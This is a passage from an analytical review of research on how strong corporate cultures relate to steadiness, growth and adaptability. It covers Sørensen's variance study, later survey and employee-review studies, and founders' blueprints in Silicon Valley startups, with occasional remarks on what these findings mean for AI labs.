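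He measured volatility by each industry's stock-market beta, which expresses how far the industry's share prices tend to move when the whole market moves. An industry with a beta of 1 moves in line with the market. Food and drug retailers had a beta of 0.617, so when the market fell by 10%, their shares would typically fall by about 6%. Computer makers had a beta of 1.317, so their shares would typically fall by about 13%.

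An ordinary regression estimates how a firm's expected performance depends on its characteristics. Sørensen also needed to estimate the spread around that expectation, so he used one equation to predict each firm's return and a second to predict how far the actual return was likely to be from that prediction, in either direction.

Suppose the first equation predicts a return of 10% a year for two chemical firms. Over three years, one firm earns 9%, 11% and 10%, and the other earns 4%, 16% and 10%. Both average the predicted 10%, but the squared gaps between prediction and result are 1, 1 and 0 for the first firm and 36, 36 and 0 for the second. If firms with stronger cultures tend to have smaller squared gaps, culture will have a negative effect on variance in the second equation, whatever its effect on average returns in the first.

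This separation is the method's main advantage, because a firm doesn't count as reliable merely for being profitable. But the method depends on good predictions. Unless the first equation took past results into account, a firm that earned four points more than predicted every year would look erratic, even though its results never changed.

Sørensen found that an increase of one standard deviation in culture strength was associated with almost 30% less variance in return on invested capital. Because variance is in squared units, the typical deviation shrinks by less than 30%. If a firm's return typically strays 5 percentage points from its expected level, the variance is 25. Reducing that by 30% gives 17.5, or a typical deviation of about 4.2 points.

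Lenders would still care about that difference, because a modest gain in steadiness can halve the number of loss-making years. Suppose a firm's expected return is 8% and its yearly returns follow a bell curve. Cutting the standard deviation from 5 points to 4.2 would reduce the frequency of losses from about one year in 18 to about one year in 35.

#### How the benefit shrinks as volatility rises

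Sørensen then let the effect of culture differ between industries. In one of his models, each additional unit of culture strength changes the logarithm of the variance by

−1.816 + 1.428 × volatility

A negative sum means that stronger cultures go with steadier results. Using the logarithm of the variance keeps the predicted variance from falling below zero and lets effects be expressed as percentages. For food and drug retail, the sum is −1.816 + 1.428 × 0.617, or about −0.935. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to that power gives 0.39, so a retailer rated one unit stronger than an otherwise similar retailer has an estimated 61% less variance. For computers, the sum is −1.816 + 1.428 × 1.317, or about +0.065, so the same difference in rating goes with an estimated 7% more variance.

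| Industry | Volatility (beta) | Effect on log variance | Variance with one more unit of culture strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and drug retail | 0.617 | −0.935 | 61% lower |
| An industry moving in line with the market | 1.000 | −0.388 | 32% lower |
| Break-even point | 1.272 | 0 | No difference |
| Computers | 1.317 | +0.065 | 7% higher |

The break-even point is 1.816 divided by 1.428, or about 1.27. Below it, strong-culture firms have steadier results, and the calmer the industry, the bigger their advantage. The percentages in the table are for one unit on the culture scale rather than one standard deviation, so they aren't directly comparable with the 30% above.

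Computers, in the last row, are only just past the break-even point, and their effect of 0.065 is tiny beside the −0.935 for retail, so the row is not evidence that strong cultures made computer companies erratic. Sørensen concluded that the reliability benefits disappear in volatile environments. The exact break-even point also deserves little weight, because it depends on two estimates, each with its own margin of error, and on the assumption that the benefit shrinks linearly as beta rises.

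The comparison also has fewer independent cases than firms. Every firm in an industry has the same beta, so the 135 firms provide only 18 levels of volatility, with seven or eight firms at each. High-beta industries may differ from low-beta ones in many other ways, including how competitive they are, how much machinery they need and how closely governments regulate them. These differences are hard to tell apart with only 18 industries.

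### What Sørensen did not find

Sørensen also expected strong-culture firms to have lower average performance in volatile industries, but his estimates didn't give this prediction statistical support. The study therefore isn't evidence that strong cultures made firms in these industries less profitable. It doesn't rule this out either, because a sample of this size could easily miss a moderate fall in average performance.

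He also did not measure learning, and had no data on whether managers noticed changes late, silenced dissenters or turned down new ideas. He inferred a difficulty in learning from the pattern of financial results, using March's reasoning to connect the two, but another process could produce the same pattern.

Suppose a firm's results vary partly because of its own mistakes and partly because of outside shocks, such as a rise in interest rates. Mistakes contribute a variance of 10 in a weak-culture firm and 4 in a strong-culture one. In a calm industry, shocks add 2 to both, so the totals are 12 and 6, and the strong-culture firm has half the variance of the other. In a volatile industry, shocks add 60 to both, so the totals are 70 and 64, and the strong-culture firm's variance is only about 9% lower.

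In this example, the strong-culture firm makes no more mistakes than before and is no slower to learn, but its advantage has become small relative to everything else affecting it. Sørensen's model would show a shrinking benefit because it works in percentages. A researcher would need to look inside the firms to distinguish this explanation from his, for example at how long each one took to respond to the same event.

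Other writers have often overstated the result. Chatman and colleagues wrote that Sørensen's work suggested strong-culture firms may perform worse, or less reliably, when their environment is changing. His theory does imply this, but his data showed only that these firms lost their advantage in reliability. Marchetti and Puranam wrote that he emphasised stronger cultures "being less effective in highly volatile sectors", which a reader could easily take to mean that they do harm there. The popular book *101 Business Ideas That Will Change the Way You Work* turned the finding into a warning that a strong culture "can hinder" reliable performance under volatile conditions.

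Perhaps people read into the numbers in Sørensen's paper what they already expected. Five years earlier, a review in the US National Research Council's *Enhancing Organizational Performance* (1997) had suggested that cultures may help in stable times and get in the way of necessary change in unstable ones, and Sørensen's paper seemed to supply the missing proof.

Managers in a fast-changing industry have a reason to weaken a strong culture if it does harm. If it merely no longer makes results steadier, they might reasonably keep it for other benefits, such as faster coordination. Sørensen's evidence supports the second possibility a little better, since he found that the benefit disappeared but did not demonstrate any harm.

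### Other explanations for the steadier profits

Steady profits could also produce strong cultures. A firm that earns much the same every year can keep its policies, managers and way of working, and its staff will probably come to agree that this way works. When profits swing between boom and crisis, a firm tends to replace its chief executive, lay people off and argue about what went wrong. Kotter and Heskett themselves listed considerable success, stable membership and continuity of leadership among the causes of strong cultures.

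The ratings can't settle the matter because they describe each firm at only one point in time. They can't show whether a firm's profits became steadier after its culture grew stronger, or the reverse. The National Research Council had warned that performance may affect culture as well as the other way round, and that only long-term studies can separate the two effects.

The difference between industries is some evidence against the idea that steady profits produce strong cultures, rather than the reverse. If that were the whole explanation, one might expect to find the link among computer makers as well as grocers, but it was missing in volatile industries. Steady profits could still be the cause, though. When outside events make every firm's results swing, no firm may stay steady long enough for its staff to settle into agreement, so the link would fade in volatile industries even if culture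 had no effect on profits.

#### Did the raters see culture, or success?

Competitors may also have judged a firm's culture by its results. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which a general impression influences people's judgement of particular qualities. Rosenzweig argues that much of the research on successful companies suffers from it because culture is vaguer than profits, so people who know that a company is thriving tend to conclude that it has a vibrant culture.

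Rosenzweig relies on an experiment by Barry Staw, a business professor. Staw had groups of people forecast a company's sales and earnings from its financial data. He then told some groups that they had done well and others that they had done badly, regardless of how they had done. Members of the groups told they had done well remembered their group as more cohesive, better at communicating and more open to change. Holmes (2007) writes in *Everything you think you know about business success you don't*, a review of Rosenzweig's book, that Rosenzweig demolishes Kotter and Heskett's evidence along with that of the best-sellers.

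The timing of the ratings makes this a real concern. Sørensen's financial data end in 1984, and Kotter and Heskett began their research in August 1987. The officers therefore rated the cultures of one another's companies after the results that the ratings were supposed to explain had become public.

Even so, the halo effect is a bigger problem for the link with average performance than for the link with steadiness. People readily credit a very profitable company with a strong culture, but it is less obvious that they would do the same for one whose profits were merely steady. Since Sørensen modelled the average and the variance separately, a rater's admiration for high profits wouldn't by itself make a firm look steady. Random errors in the officers' ratings are also less of a problem than bias, because they would normally hide part of a real relationship rather than create a false one.

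The weak point is the item about long-standing policies, because it may make the rating partly a measure of the steadiness it is meant to explain. A firm that had a terrible year in 1982 and abandoned its strategy would score badly on that item and also have a high variance. The reverse would be true of a firm that came through the year easily.

Size could mislead the raters in a similar way. People in an industry are more likely to know the "style" of its largest firm than of its ninth-largest. Large firms also tend to have steadier results, because a good year in one division can offset a bad year in another. Comparing firms with similar numbers of employees removes much of this problem. Fame is harder to adjust for, and it may bring a company both a reputation for having a "style" and loyal customers.

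The halo effect can just as easily create evidence against strong cultures. Rosenzweig points out that managers at Dell, the computer maker, had been looking for new sources of growth since the late 1990s and had expanded into storage, printers and televisions. When the company faltered in the mid-2000s, commentators still called it complacent and reluctant to change. They had inferred a rigid culture from disappointing results. Anyone who picks failed companies and then looks for stubborn convictions in them risks making the same mistake, including Kotter and Heskett with their 20 harmful cultures. Sørensen at least avoided this problem, since he didn't choose his firms for having failed.

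#### What beta misses

Beta measures how strongly an industry's shares respond to the whole market, which often depends on the business cycle. When the economy slows, families put off buying a car but still buy groceries. A car maker can therefore have a high beta even if cars and manufacturing methods hardly change. Conversely, a discovery that transforms one industry but doesn't affect the rest of the market may barely change that industry's beta.

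The years Sørensen studied included recessions in 1980 and 1981–82 and very high interest rates. Strong-culture firms in high-beta industries were probably coping partly with a fall in demand that later reversed. A firm can get through that by cutting costs and waiting, so it is a poor test of whether people can give up a belief that has become permanently false, such as that customers will always want mainframes.

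Beta also can't distinguish a lasting change from repeated swings, a difference that mattered in Posen and Levinthal's simulations. For AI labs, the most important uncertainty is what the technology will be able to do and how it will behave. Sørensen's results apply to that kind of change only if firms that cope badly with market swings also cope badly with new technical evidence. This is plausible, but he didn't test it.

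#### A different result from the same ratings

The Chicago Booth article on Burt's research reports that strong-culture firms had steadier results than other firms in highly competitive industries such as motor vehicles, airlines and clothing, but more erratic results in less competitive ones such as pharmaceuticals, retail and personal care. Sørensen, by contrast, treated food and drug retail as a calm industry, where a strong culture should make results much steadier.

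Much of the conflict may come from different definitions of "steady". Sørensen looked at company accounts and counted a firm as reliable if its returns stayed close to their expected level. Burt looked at share prices and counted a firm as stable if its shares rose and fell with the market from day to day. A car maker's shares could follow every turn of the market and also amplify each one. Following the market would make the firm stable by Burt's definition, but amplifying its moves would help give the industry a high beta, which Sørensen counted as volatile.

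The two sets of results weaken any simple rule about when strong cultures bring stability, though they don't refute each other. Both teams used ratings from the same survey, but the answer depended on whether they used accounting figures or share prices and whether they sorted industries by volatility or by competition. An airline manager would find encouragement in one study and, if airlines have a high beta, a warning in the other.

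Because the studies share their ratings, they also share any errors in them, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between studies with separate data. No one appears to have repeated Sørensen's variance test with fresh ratings and new firms, although his paper is more than twenty years old and people cite it as though the matter were settled. A proper repeat would rate cultures first, then track profits, and would measure technological change directly.

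Data on culture are easier to get than they used to be. Marchetti and Puranam built a measure of culture strength from 2.9 million employee reviews of some 95,000 American companies. They found stronger cultures in firms that were older, smaller and less spread out, as theory predicts. Employee reviews can show how much people within a firm agree, which rival executives can only guess at.

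## Employee surveys and reviews: whether a strong culture can also be adaptable

Employees can describe their firm's norms and how widely people share them. Researchers can use their answers to test whether a strong culture still slows a firm down when the shared norm is to adapt.

In an early study, *Predicting Corporate Performance from Organizational Culture* (1992), Gordon and DiTomaso used a survey of about 850 managers at 11 US insurance companies. They found that insurers grew faster over the next few years if their managers gave similar answers, whatever those answers were. Insurers also grew faster if their managers said that the company valued adaptability, which was measured with two scales, one for innovation and risk-taking and one for "action orientation". With only 11 companies, one or two unusual insurers could account for either correlation. We also can't tell from two separate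 correlations how agreement and adaptability work together.

### Consistency helps growth in adaptable firms, but not profitability

Kotrba, Gillespie and colleagues (2012), in *Do consistent corporate cultures have better business performance?*, tested the combination on a much larger sample, using survey answers collected between 1995 and 2005 from 88,879 people at 137 public companies in 30 industries. Employees rated 60 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Fifteen statements measured consistency, meaning that members share core values, can reach agreement and coordinate across departments. Another fifteen measured adaptability, meaning that the company responds to change, understands its customers and learns.

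Consistency in this sense is how united people think their company is. If every employee of a quarrelsome firm said that its staff shared no values, the firm would score low on consistency. Gordon and DiTomaso's approach would have counted its culture as strong, because the employees' answers agreed perfectly.

Kotrba and her co-authors looked for interactions, cases where the effect of one quality depends on the level of another. They found one for the market-to-book ratio, which compares a company's stock market value with the shareholders' equity in its accounts. A year after the survey, the more consistent companies had higher ratios among adaptable companies but lower ratios among less adaptable ones. Sales growth followed the same pattern. By both measures, companies that were neither consistent nor adaptable did better than companies that were consistent but unadaptable.

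The interaction reversed for return on assets (net income divided by total assets). In the less adaptable companies, a one-standard-deviation rise in consistency went with a return about 0.57 standard deviations higher the following year, compared with only 0.04 in the more adaptable companies. Kotrba and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggested afterwards that a united firm can be very profitable for a while by running its existing business well and ignoring changes in the market, at the expense of later growth. This is plausible, but they followed returns for only two years, which is too short to see a later decline.

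The growth results also depend on timing. The interaction for market-to-book was significant after one year but not after two, and the one for sales growth appeared only between the second and third years. Kotrba and colleagues think investors may have anticipated sales that came later. That could explain why the sales growth interaction appeared later, but not why the market-to-book interaction faded. The unexpected result for return on assets was the only one that held in both periods they tested.

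All the companies had chosen to take the survey, so they may care more about culture than most. Kotrba worked for the consultancy behind the survey, and a co-author, Daniel Denison, was its chief executive, though they published a result that contradicted their hypothesis. A bigger problem is that several of the adaptability statements are about how well the company responds to customers and to change. Employees who see sales rising may well conclude that it responds well, which is the halo effect again.

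### A test in technology firms

Chatman and colleagues asked people to describe their company's norms rather than how well it was coping. In autumn 2009 they contacted alumni of three business schools on the US West Coast, and 880 people at 56 large hardware, software and internet companies took part. The researchers tested their hypothesis on 39 of these companies, after dropping two whose respondents all worked abroad, twelve with too few respondents, and three that other companies had since bought.

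The study used the 54-statement sorting task, which has a fixed number of places in each of its nine categories. Only two statements could go in the "most characteristic" category and two in the "least characteristic", while twelve had to go in the middle. A loyal employee therefore couldn't describe the company as outstanding at everything. Someone who put "fast moving" and "being innovative" in the "most characteristic" category had no room left in it for "having integrity".

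The consensus score reflects how closely each person's ranking of the 54 statements matched the company's average ranking. Chatman and her co-authors calculated it with the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates how reliably a sample of people would reproduce the profile the whole workforce would give. Scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.97 and averaged 0.82.

In its standard form, this formula gives a higher score when more people answer, even if they agree no more closely. Suppose the rankings of two people at a company correlate at 0.2 on average. The company would score about 0.56 with five respondents and about 0.88 with thirty. Chatman and colleagues took account of the number of employees but not the number of respondents. Companies that employed many graduates of these business schools might therefore have looked more united than they were, and might also have been growing faster for unrelated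 reasons.

To score adaptability, the researchers looked for statements that people tended to rank high or low together. Seven statements counted towards it, including "risk taking", "being willing to experiment" and "being quick to take advantage of opportunities". Four counted against it: "predictability", "being rule oriented", "making your numbers" and "being careful". A company's score was the average across its respondents. Companies with higher scores used more words like "adapt" and "novel" in their annual reports, and their research spending grew more over the next three years, so the score seems to reflect real differences between companies. Chatman and colleagues call the score the intensity of the norm, but it measures how typical of the company respondents think the norm is. The sorting task doesn't show whether colleagues would rebuke someone for playing it safe.

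#### What happened by 2012

The hypothesis was that consensus would help a company more if its people also stressed adaptability. Chatman and colleagues compared the companies' financial results in 2012, adjusting for their results in 2009, their size and whether they sold hardware, software or both. They used logarithms of the financial figures, so that a few giant companies didn't dominate. For net income, the effect of one standard deviation more consensus was roughly

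0.35 + 0.30 × adaptability

where adaptability is the number of standard deviations above or below the average company, and the effect is in standard deviations of log net income. The 0.30 is the interaction. For an adaptable company, one standard deviation above the average, the effect is 0.65. For a company one standard deviation below the average, it is 0.05. The table gives the same approximate calculation for all three outcomes.

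| Outcome in 2012 | Interaction | Effect of more consensus in a less adaptable firm | Effect of more consensus in a more adaptable firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net income | 0.30 | +0.05 | +0.65 |
| Revenue | 0.20 | −0.18 | +0.22 |
| Operating cash flow | 0.34 | −0.29 | +0.39 |

The interactions for net income and revenue were significant at p < 0.01. The one for cash flow was significant only at p < 0.10, so chance alone could produce one that large up to one time in ten. All three are in the same direction, which is encouraging, but they are far from independent because they describe the same 39 companies over the same three years. The 2009 figures for net income and cash flow hardly predicted the 2012 figures, so adjusting for them may have removed little of the difference that already existed between companies. The revenue result is the most convincing evidence about growth.

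Chatman and colleagues had not expected adaptable companies with low consensus to do badly. These companies had the worst results for net income and revenue, worse even than companies with neither quality, possibly because their attempts to adapt were uncoordinated. If the engineers rush out an experimental product while the sales team tries selling to a different kind of customer, both have followed the norm of adaptability, but the company may still sell very little.

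The researchers looked for support for this idea in a rough measure of conflict. A company scored high if people ranked "high levels of conflict" as typical of it and ranked honesty and free sharing of information as untypical. Adaptable companies with high consensus scored highest and also performed best. Chatman and colleagues suggest that people in these companies argue constructively, as at Intel, while those in low-consensus companies find conflict obstructive. But they had no data on how people interpreted conflict, and Intel was not aiming for the lack of honesty and shared information that also raised a company's score.

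#### Did success come first?

Successful companies might find it easier both to experiment and to agree about their culture. To check this, Chatman and colleagues tested whether financial results from 2006 to 2008 were related to the combination of consensus and adaptability in 2009. Only one of nine tests was significant, the one for revenue in 2008. The combination was more strongly related to results from 2010 to 2012 than to the earlier results.

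This is fairly good evidence that past profits did not create the cultures, but expected success could still have influenced them. Employees who know that a promising product is nearly ready may agree that their company is innovative a year before the product earns anything. Chatman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish cause and suggest measuring culture every year.

### Whether this overturns Sørensen's finding

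Chatman and colleagues presented their study as an alternative to the claim that strong cultures hold firms back in turbulent conditions. But they studied growth, whereas Sørensen's main finding was about variance in performance. Because they compared 2012 with 2009, a company whose revenue doubled steadily would look the same as one whose revenue collapsed and then recovered to twice its 2009 level.

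The study also covers a single turbulent industry, so it cannot test whether the benefits of a strong culture shrink as volatility rises. That would require comparing calm industries with volatile ones. The results are more relevant to Sørensen's other expectation, that strong-culture firms would perform worse on average in volatile industries, which his own data did not confirm. Chatman and colleagues' figures suggest that this may be true of firms that put little emphasis on adaptability, but not of those that emphasize it heavily.

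Chatman and colleagues also proposed an explanation for Sørensen's result. The strong-culture companies in his data probably included some whose norms encouraged uniform behaviour, such as Quaker Oats, and others whose norms encouraged adaptability, such as Hewlett-Packard. Averaging the two kinds together would hide the difference. Rival executives might also have mistaken the varied behaviour at an adaptable company for a weak culture. Both suggestions are reasonable, but nobody had measured the norms of the companies in Sørensen's data, and Chatman and colleagues were guessing which companies belonged to which kind.

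Sørensen had argued that a firm with a strong culture of exploration would struggle if conditions came to reward efficiency, because its people would be as attached to exploring as other firms' people are to their routines. Suppose a software company has prospered by launching ten experimental products a year, but its customers then settle on one standard product and want it to be cheap and dependable. Staff who admire risk-taking and look down on "making your numbers" may keep launching experiments.

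O'Reilly, one of Chatman's co-authors, made a similar point in an interview with Stanford's business school (Holton, 2014). He said that success in a mature business requires almost the opposite of an adaptive culture: meeting financial targets, avoiding risks, concentrating on today's customers and improving in small steps. He was warning that these habits later cause companies to miss new markets. But if mature businesses do need these habits, a strong culture of experimentation also suits only some conditions.

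The disagreement depends largely on what "adaptability" means. Chatman and colleagues define it as responding to outside change, which would include becoming more cautious or more efficient when circumstances call for it. Sørensen's objection would not apply to a firm with that ability. However, their scale measures a taste for speed, risk and experiment, so a company that switched promptly from experiments to careful cost control would score lower. The study therefore shows that a shared taste for exploration was associated with growth in an industry that rewarded exploration at the time. Kotrba and colleagues' results also fit Sørensen's view, since the combination that was associated with higher growth brought no advantage in return on assets.

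The scale's treatment of caution makes these findings awkward to apply to AI labs. "Being careful" counted against adaptability more heavily than any other statement. The scale could therefore rate a lab as unadaptable for testing its models slowly and thoroughly, even if the lab changed its plans whenever a test gave a surprising result. It could also give a very high score to a lab that moved fast on an assumption it never examined.

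### Disagreement between people and variety within each person

Corritore, Goldberg and Srivastava (2020) pointed out in *Duality in Diversity* that a firm can get variety from individuals who each hold several ideas. Much of this debate assumes instead that variety comes from differences between people. For example, a company with 100 employees might have two beliefs about how to work, "move quickly" and "check everything". If half the employees hold only the first and half hold only the second, the company has a lot of variety but no belief that everyone shares. If all 100 hold both and choose between them as the situation requires, the company has variety and everyone shares the same beliefs.

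The sorting task can't distinguish these companies well, because it makes everyone spread the statements over the nine categories in the same proportions. Corritore and his co-authors instead used 512,246 employee reviews posted on the website Glassdoor between 2008 and 2015, covering 492 public companies. They trained a computer program on passages in which employees explicitly mentioned culture, and it grouped words that tend to occur together into 500 topics. One topic included "quality" and "quantity", and another included "entrepreneur", "initiative" and "creative". The program then estimated how much of each review was about each topic.

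The researchers measured disagreement between people as the average difference in topic mix between all pairs of reviews of a company from the same quarter. Two reviews with the same mix differ by 0, and two with no topic in common differ by 1. They measured variety within each person by how widely a typical review spread over the topics. They squared each topic's share of a review and added up the squares, so a lower total means more variety. A review devoted to one topic gets 1, and a review split evenly between two gets 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.5. In the imaginary company of 100 people, the divided workforce would have high disagreement and little individual variety, and the other workforce would have the reverse.

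Companies whose reviewers differed more from one another were less profitable. When Corritore and colleagues compared companies of similar size in the same industry and quarter, one standard deviation more disagreement went with a return on assets about 0.35 percentage points lower, against an average of 1.45%. Variety within each person was unrelated to profitability once they adjusted for disagreement, but it did go with several signs of innovation:

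| One standard deviation more variety within each person | Approximate difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Tobin's Q (the market value of a company's assets relative to their book value) | +0.15 |
| Number of patents | +0.07 |
| Earlier patents cited per patent | +0.25 |

These effects are small, and the largest is for the weakest indicator, the number of earlier patents that a company's patents cite. Corritore and colleagues treat a high number as a sign of technological importance. How often later patents cite the company's own would be a better sign, but their data were too recent to measure it.

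They concluded that firms need not choose between coordination and creativity, and gave Netflix as an example. The company hires and dismisses people according to cultural fit, yet in its 126-page statement of culture it asks for both selfless teamwork and a relentless pursuit of individual performance. Chatman and colleagues cite a compatible result from a study of 271 manufacturing plants. Plants whose members valued both flexibility and control introduced a new process technology faster and more completely.

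The review study's main weakness is that it measures what people write about, which may not be what they believe. Suppose one reviewer writes that the company puts quality before quantity and another writes that it puts quantity before quality. The program ignores word order, so it would count them as agreeing completely. It would count two contented colleagues as disagreeing if one wrote about teamwork and the other about travel. And a reviewer who covers many topics may simply be thorough.

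The researchers also compared companies with one another, because few companies' cultures changed enough over the period to study changes within a company. They therefore can't show that a company becomes more inventive after its employees adopt a wider range of ideas. Patents are a poor guide to whether a company revises its beliefs. Xerox, for example, invented a personal computer and still concluded that it would fail.

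Even so, the distinction undermines one step in the argument that strong cultures must learn slowly. In March's simulation, a member has at most one opinion about each fact, so complete agreement leaves the organisation with no alternatives. People who share a range of ideas can agree and still have alternatives, but this helps only if the range includes the right idea. For example, everyone at an AI lab might value both speed and caution, and argue well about when each should take priority, without anyone doubting the lab's original forecast of what its models would be able to do.

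### Newer evidence from reviews and messages

Whether disagreement does harm may depend on who disagrees with whom. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dual faces of cultural heterogeneity in firm growth*, analysed more than two million employee reviews of companies listed in the US. Cultural differences within senior management, and among ordinary employees, went with better performance, while differences between the two groups went with worse performance. This may be compatible with Corritore and colleagues' finding that disagreement among reviewers went with lower profitability, because a single measure for the whole company mixes disagreement among colleagues with disagreement between staff and their bosses. Zhang and colleagues also focused mainly on growth. Their result suggests that a company could benefit from disagreement among its executives and still suffer if employees and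 executives saw the culture differently.

A strong culture may also replace some of the work of managers. Marchetti and Puranam (2025), in *Are less hierarchical firms organized around stronger cultures?*, combined 1.5 million Glassdoor reviews of 23,000 American firms with data from 42 million professional profiles, and found that firms with stronger cultures had less managerial hierarchy. If shared norms do replace supervisors, a firm that loosened its culture to learn faster might need more managers to coordinate its work, but the correlation alone doesn't establish whether it would.

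Researchers can also use reviews to test whether steady results produce strong cultures, one of the alternative explanations for Sørensen's finding. An essay in the dissertation *Essays on cultural heterogeneity and firm performance* uses Glassdoor reviews to track consensus over time and examine how it responds to volatile performance.

All this work depends on who writes the reviews and how researchers score them. Corritore and colleagues state that Glassdoor checks that reviewers are employees. Martirosyan and Kamdar (2025), in *Do Employee Verification Mechanisms Alter Cultural Signals in Employer Reviews?*, describe its posts as fully anonymous and contrast it with Blind, which requires proof of employment. Different language models can also give the same passage different scores, a problem that *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) examines for several measures, including corporate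 culture. In that study, the models were told to give an overall culture score reflecting the "strength and clarity" of the signals in the text. Such a score would describe how emphatically a passage presents a culture, but not whether other employees agree.

Messages between colleagues avoid some of these problems, since people write them to do their work, not to review their employer. Goldberg, Srivastava and co-authors compared the language of employees' emails at a mid-sized firm with its personnel records. As Corritore and colleagues summarise the work, people who followed their colleagues' linguistic norms did better in the firm. People can write like their colleagues without sharing their beliefs, but a reward for fitting in gives doubters another reason to keep quiet.

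## Firms followed from their founding: how long early culture lasts

Surveys and reviews mostly describe a company at one moment or over a few years, so to find out how long founders' influence lasts, researchers have to follow companies from early in their lives. Research on this influence, known as imprinting, goes back to the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who argued in 1965 that organisations take their form from the period when they were founded and often keep it long afterwards.

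In 1984 Michael Hannan and John Freeman added structural inertia, a theory of why change is dangerous. Organisations that work reliably are more likely to survive, but the settled routines that make them reliable also make them hard to change. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, explain that the danger is greatest for core features such as mission, form of authority and core technology. A university can replace its textbooks every year with little disruption, but if it replaced its liberal arts courses with vocational training, people would ask what kind of place it had become.

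### The founders' blueprints

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies tested these ideas on young technology companies in Silicon Valley, most of them in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors or medical technology. When researchers first visited in the mid-1990s, each company had at least ten employees, and the typical one was six years old. The researchers asked a founder whether they had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind", and asked the current chief executive the same question about the present. They sorted the answers by what would keep employees at the company, whom it would hire and how it would coordinate work, and five combinations stood out.

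| Blueprint | What keeps people | Whom to hire | How to coordinate work | Founders (of 156) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | People with the right skills | Informal control by colleagues | 49 |
| Star | Challenging work | People with long-term potential | Professional standards | 13 |
| Commitment | A sense of belonging | People who fit the culture | Informal control by colleagues | 11 |
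| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | People with the right skills | Formal procedures | 8 |
| Autocracy | Money | People with the right skills | Direct supervision | 5 |

The other 70 founders described some other mixture.

A star company resembles an AI lab that competes for exceptional researchers and leaves them alone to work. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) report in *Labor Pains* that 42% of companies in medical technology and research started with the star blueprint, compared with under 2% elsewhere. They think founders borrowed it from academic science.

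A commitment company resembles a mission-driven lab, but less closely. Its founders wanted employees to feel attached to the company as they would to a family. People who join a lab for a cause may be just as devoted, but someone who joined to prevent disasters might also leave for that reason.

The founder's blueprint predicted how many managers and administrators a company had, but the current chief executive's didn't. This suggests that founders hadn't misremembered their original intentions or revised them to match how things turned out. If they had, the current chief executive's blueprint should have been the better guide to how the company was organised when the researchers visited. In *The Road Taken*, Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996) also found that founders' blueprints predicted which personnel policies the first 100 companies adopted, and when.

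Founders' ideas left traces, but companies often changed the original blueprint. In 75 of the 156 companies, nearly half, the chief executive's blueprint differed from the founder's on at least one of the three questions. In *Labor Pains*, 57% of the companies still led by a founder had kept the whole blueprint, compared with 23% of those with a later chief executive.

### How the commitment and star companies fared

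Hannan and his co-authors tracked the companies until June 2001. They counted a company as a failure if it closed, vanished or sold itself in circumstances that observers described as a defeat. By that definition, 28 of 154 companies failed, none of them commitment companies.

The survival of all 11 companies is weak evidence, because if each had faced the average 18% risk of failure, there would still be about a one in nine chance that all of them survived. The evidence on flotation, a company's first sale of shares to the public, is somewhat stronger. At any given time, a company with a commitment founder was about three times as likely to float as one with an engineering founder. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts* called the commitment model the winner on this measure, and noted that people usually associate the model with large companies in stable industries.

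After flotation, star companies grew fastest in market value, by about 6% a month more than engineering companies. Commitment companies grew slightly more slowly than engineering companies, but that difference could easily be chance. Only 42 companies floated during the study, and few of them can have been star companies. Most star companies were also in medical technology or research, so it is hard to separate the effect of the blueprint from that of the business. Hannan and colleagues describe the star model as high-risk and high-return. Their estimates support the high returns but don't show that star companies failed more often.

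### The cost of changing the blueprint

Companies that had changed their blueprint were about three times as likely to fail as similar companies that hadn't. Hiring an outside chief executive made no appreciable difference to the risk of failure if the blueprint stayed the same. Neither change clearly affected a company's chances of going public.

Among companies that did go public, those that had changed their blueprint without hiring an outside chief executive grew about 5% a month more slowly. Hannan and colleagues compound this over three years and conclude that a company with a stable blueprint would be worth 5.8 times as much as an otherwise identical one that had changed. That figure is probably too high even by their own estimates. In their equation, a company keeps only about 98% of any lead (measured in logarithms) each month, but they left this out of the calculation. Including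 it reduces the ratio to about 3.6.

Financial trouble could explain part of the damage. In an article for Stanford's business school, Rigoglioso (2007) quotes Hannan as saying that companies often changed how they managed employees to cut costs, and reports that some did so under pressure from investors during a financial crunch. A company running out of money may tighten its controls and then fail for lack of money. The researchers adjusted for revenue and venture capital and counted only failures after the interviews. But revenue doesn't measure how many months of cash a company has left, so the threefold risk may overstate the harm that the change itself did.

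#### Who leaves

*Labor Pains* examined one way a change might do harm, which is by driving employees away. The researchers had staff turnover figures from 101 of the companies for the years 1991 to 1995. On average, 13% of employees left each year. The equation predicts the square root of turnover, a common way to stop a few extreme values from dominating:

√turnover = 2.594 + 0.660 × number of dimensions changed

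Predicted turnover is about 7% a year (2.594²) for a company that kept its blueprint and about 21% (4.574²) for one that changed all three dimensions, a difference of about 14 percentage points. The article mistakenly reports a difference of only 3.92 points because it squares the effect of the change without first adding the constant.

At an annual turnover of 21%, fewer than two-fifths of the original staff would still be there after four years, compared with about three-quarters at 7%.

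Those who left seem to have been mainly long-serving employees. For each dimension that had changed, the share of staff with six months' service or less was about 5 percentage points higher, and the share with at least five years' service was about 5 points lower, even after adjusting for recent turnover. The evidence is indirect because the researchers didn't know who had left. If March's simulation is a guide, losing long-serving employees might make a company less knowledgeable now but easier to change later.

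The researchers couldn't date the changes of blueprint, so high turnover may have caused the changes rather than resulted from them. One result counts against this. Companies that replaced their chief executive had higher turnover, but the link largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for changes of blueprint. Employees apparently objected more to the new way of working than to the new chief executive.

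Employees may also have minded a change more when the company's first chief executive imposed it. Turnover after a change was highest in companies still led by their first chief executive, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Baron and colleagues suggest that founders make implicit promises to early employees, who feel betrayed if the same founder breaks them. If so, founders who still run an AI lab could find it harder than a successor would to revise what they told their first recruits, even when the evidence justifies it.

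Leaving the commitment or star model for an irregular mixture seemed to raise turnover more than leaving other models did, but only five companies made that move. Hannan told Rigoglioso that formal controls work better as a company grows, and that moving to them from a star or commitment model is dangerous. A lab that grows from 50 people to several thousand would find it hard to avoid a change of this kind.

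### Turning earnings calls into a culture score

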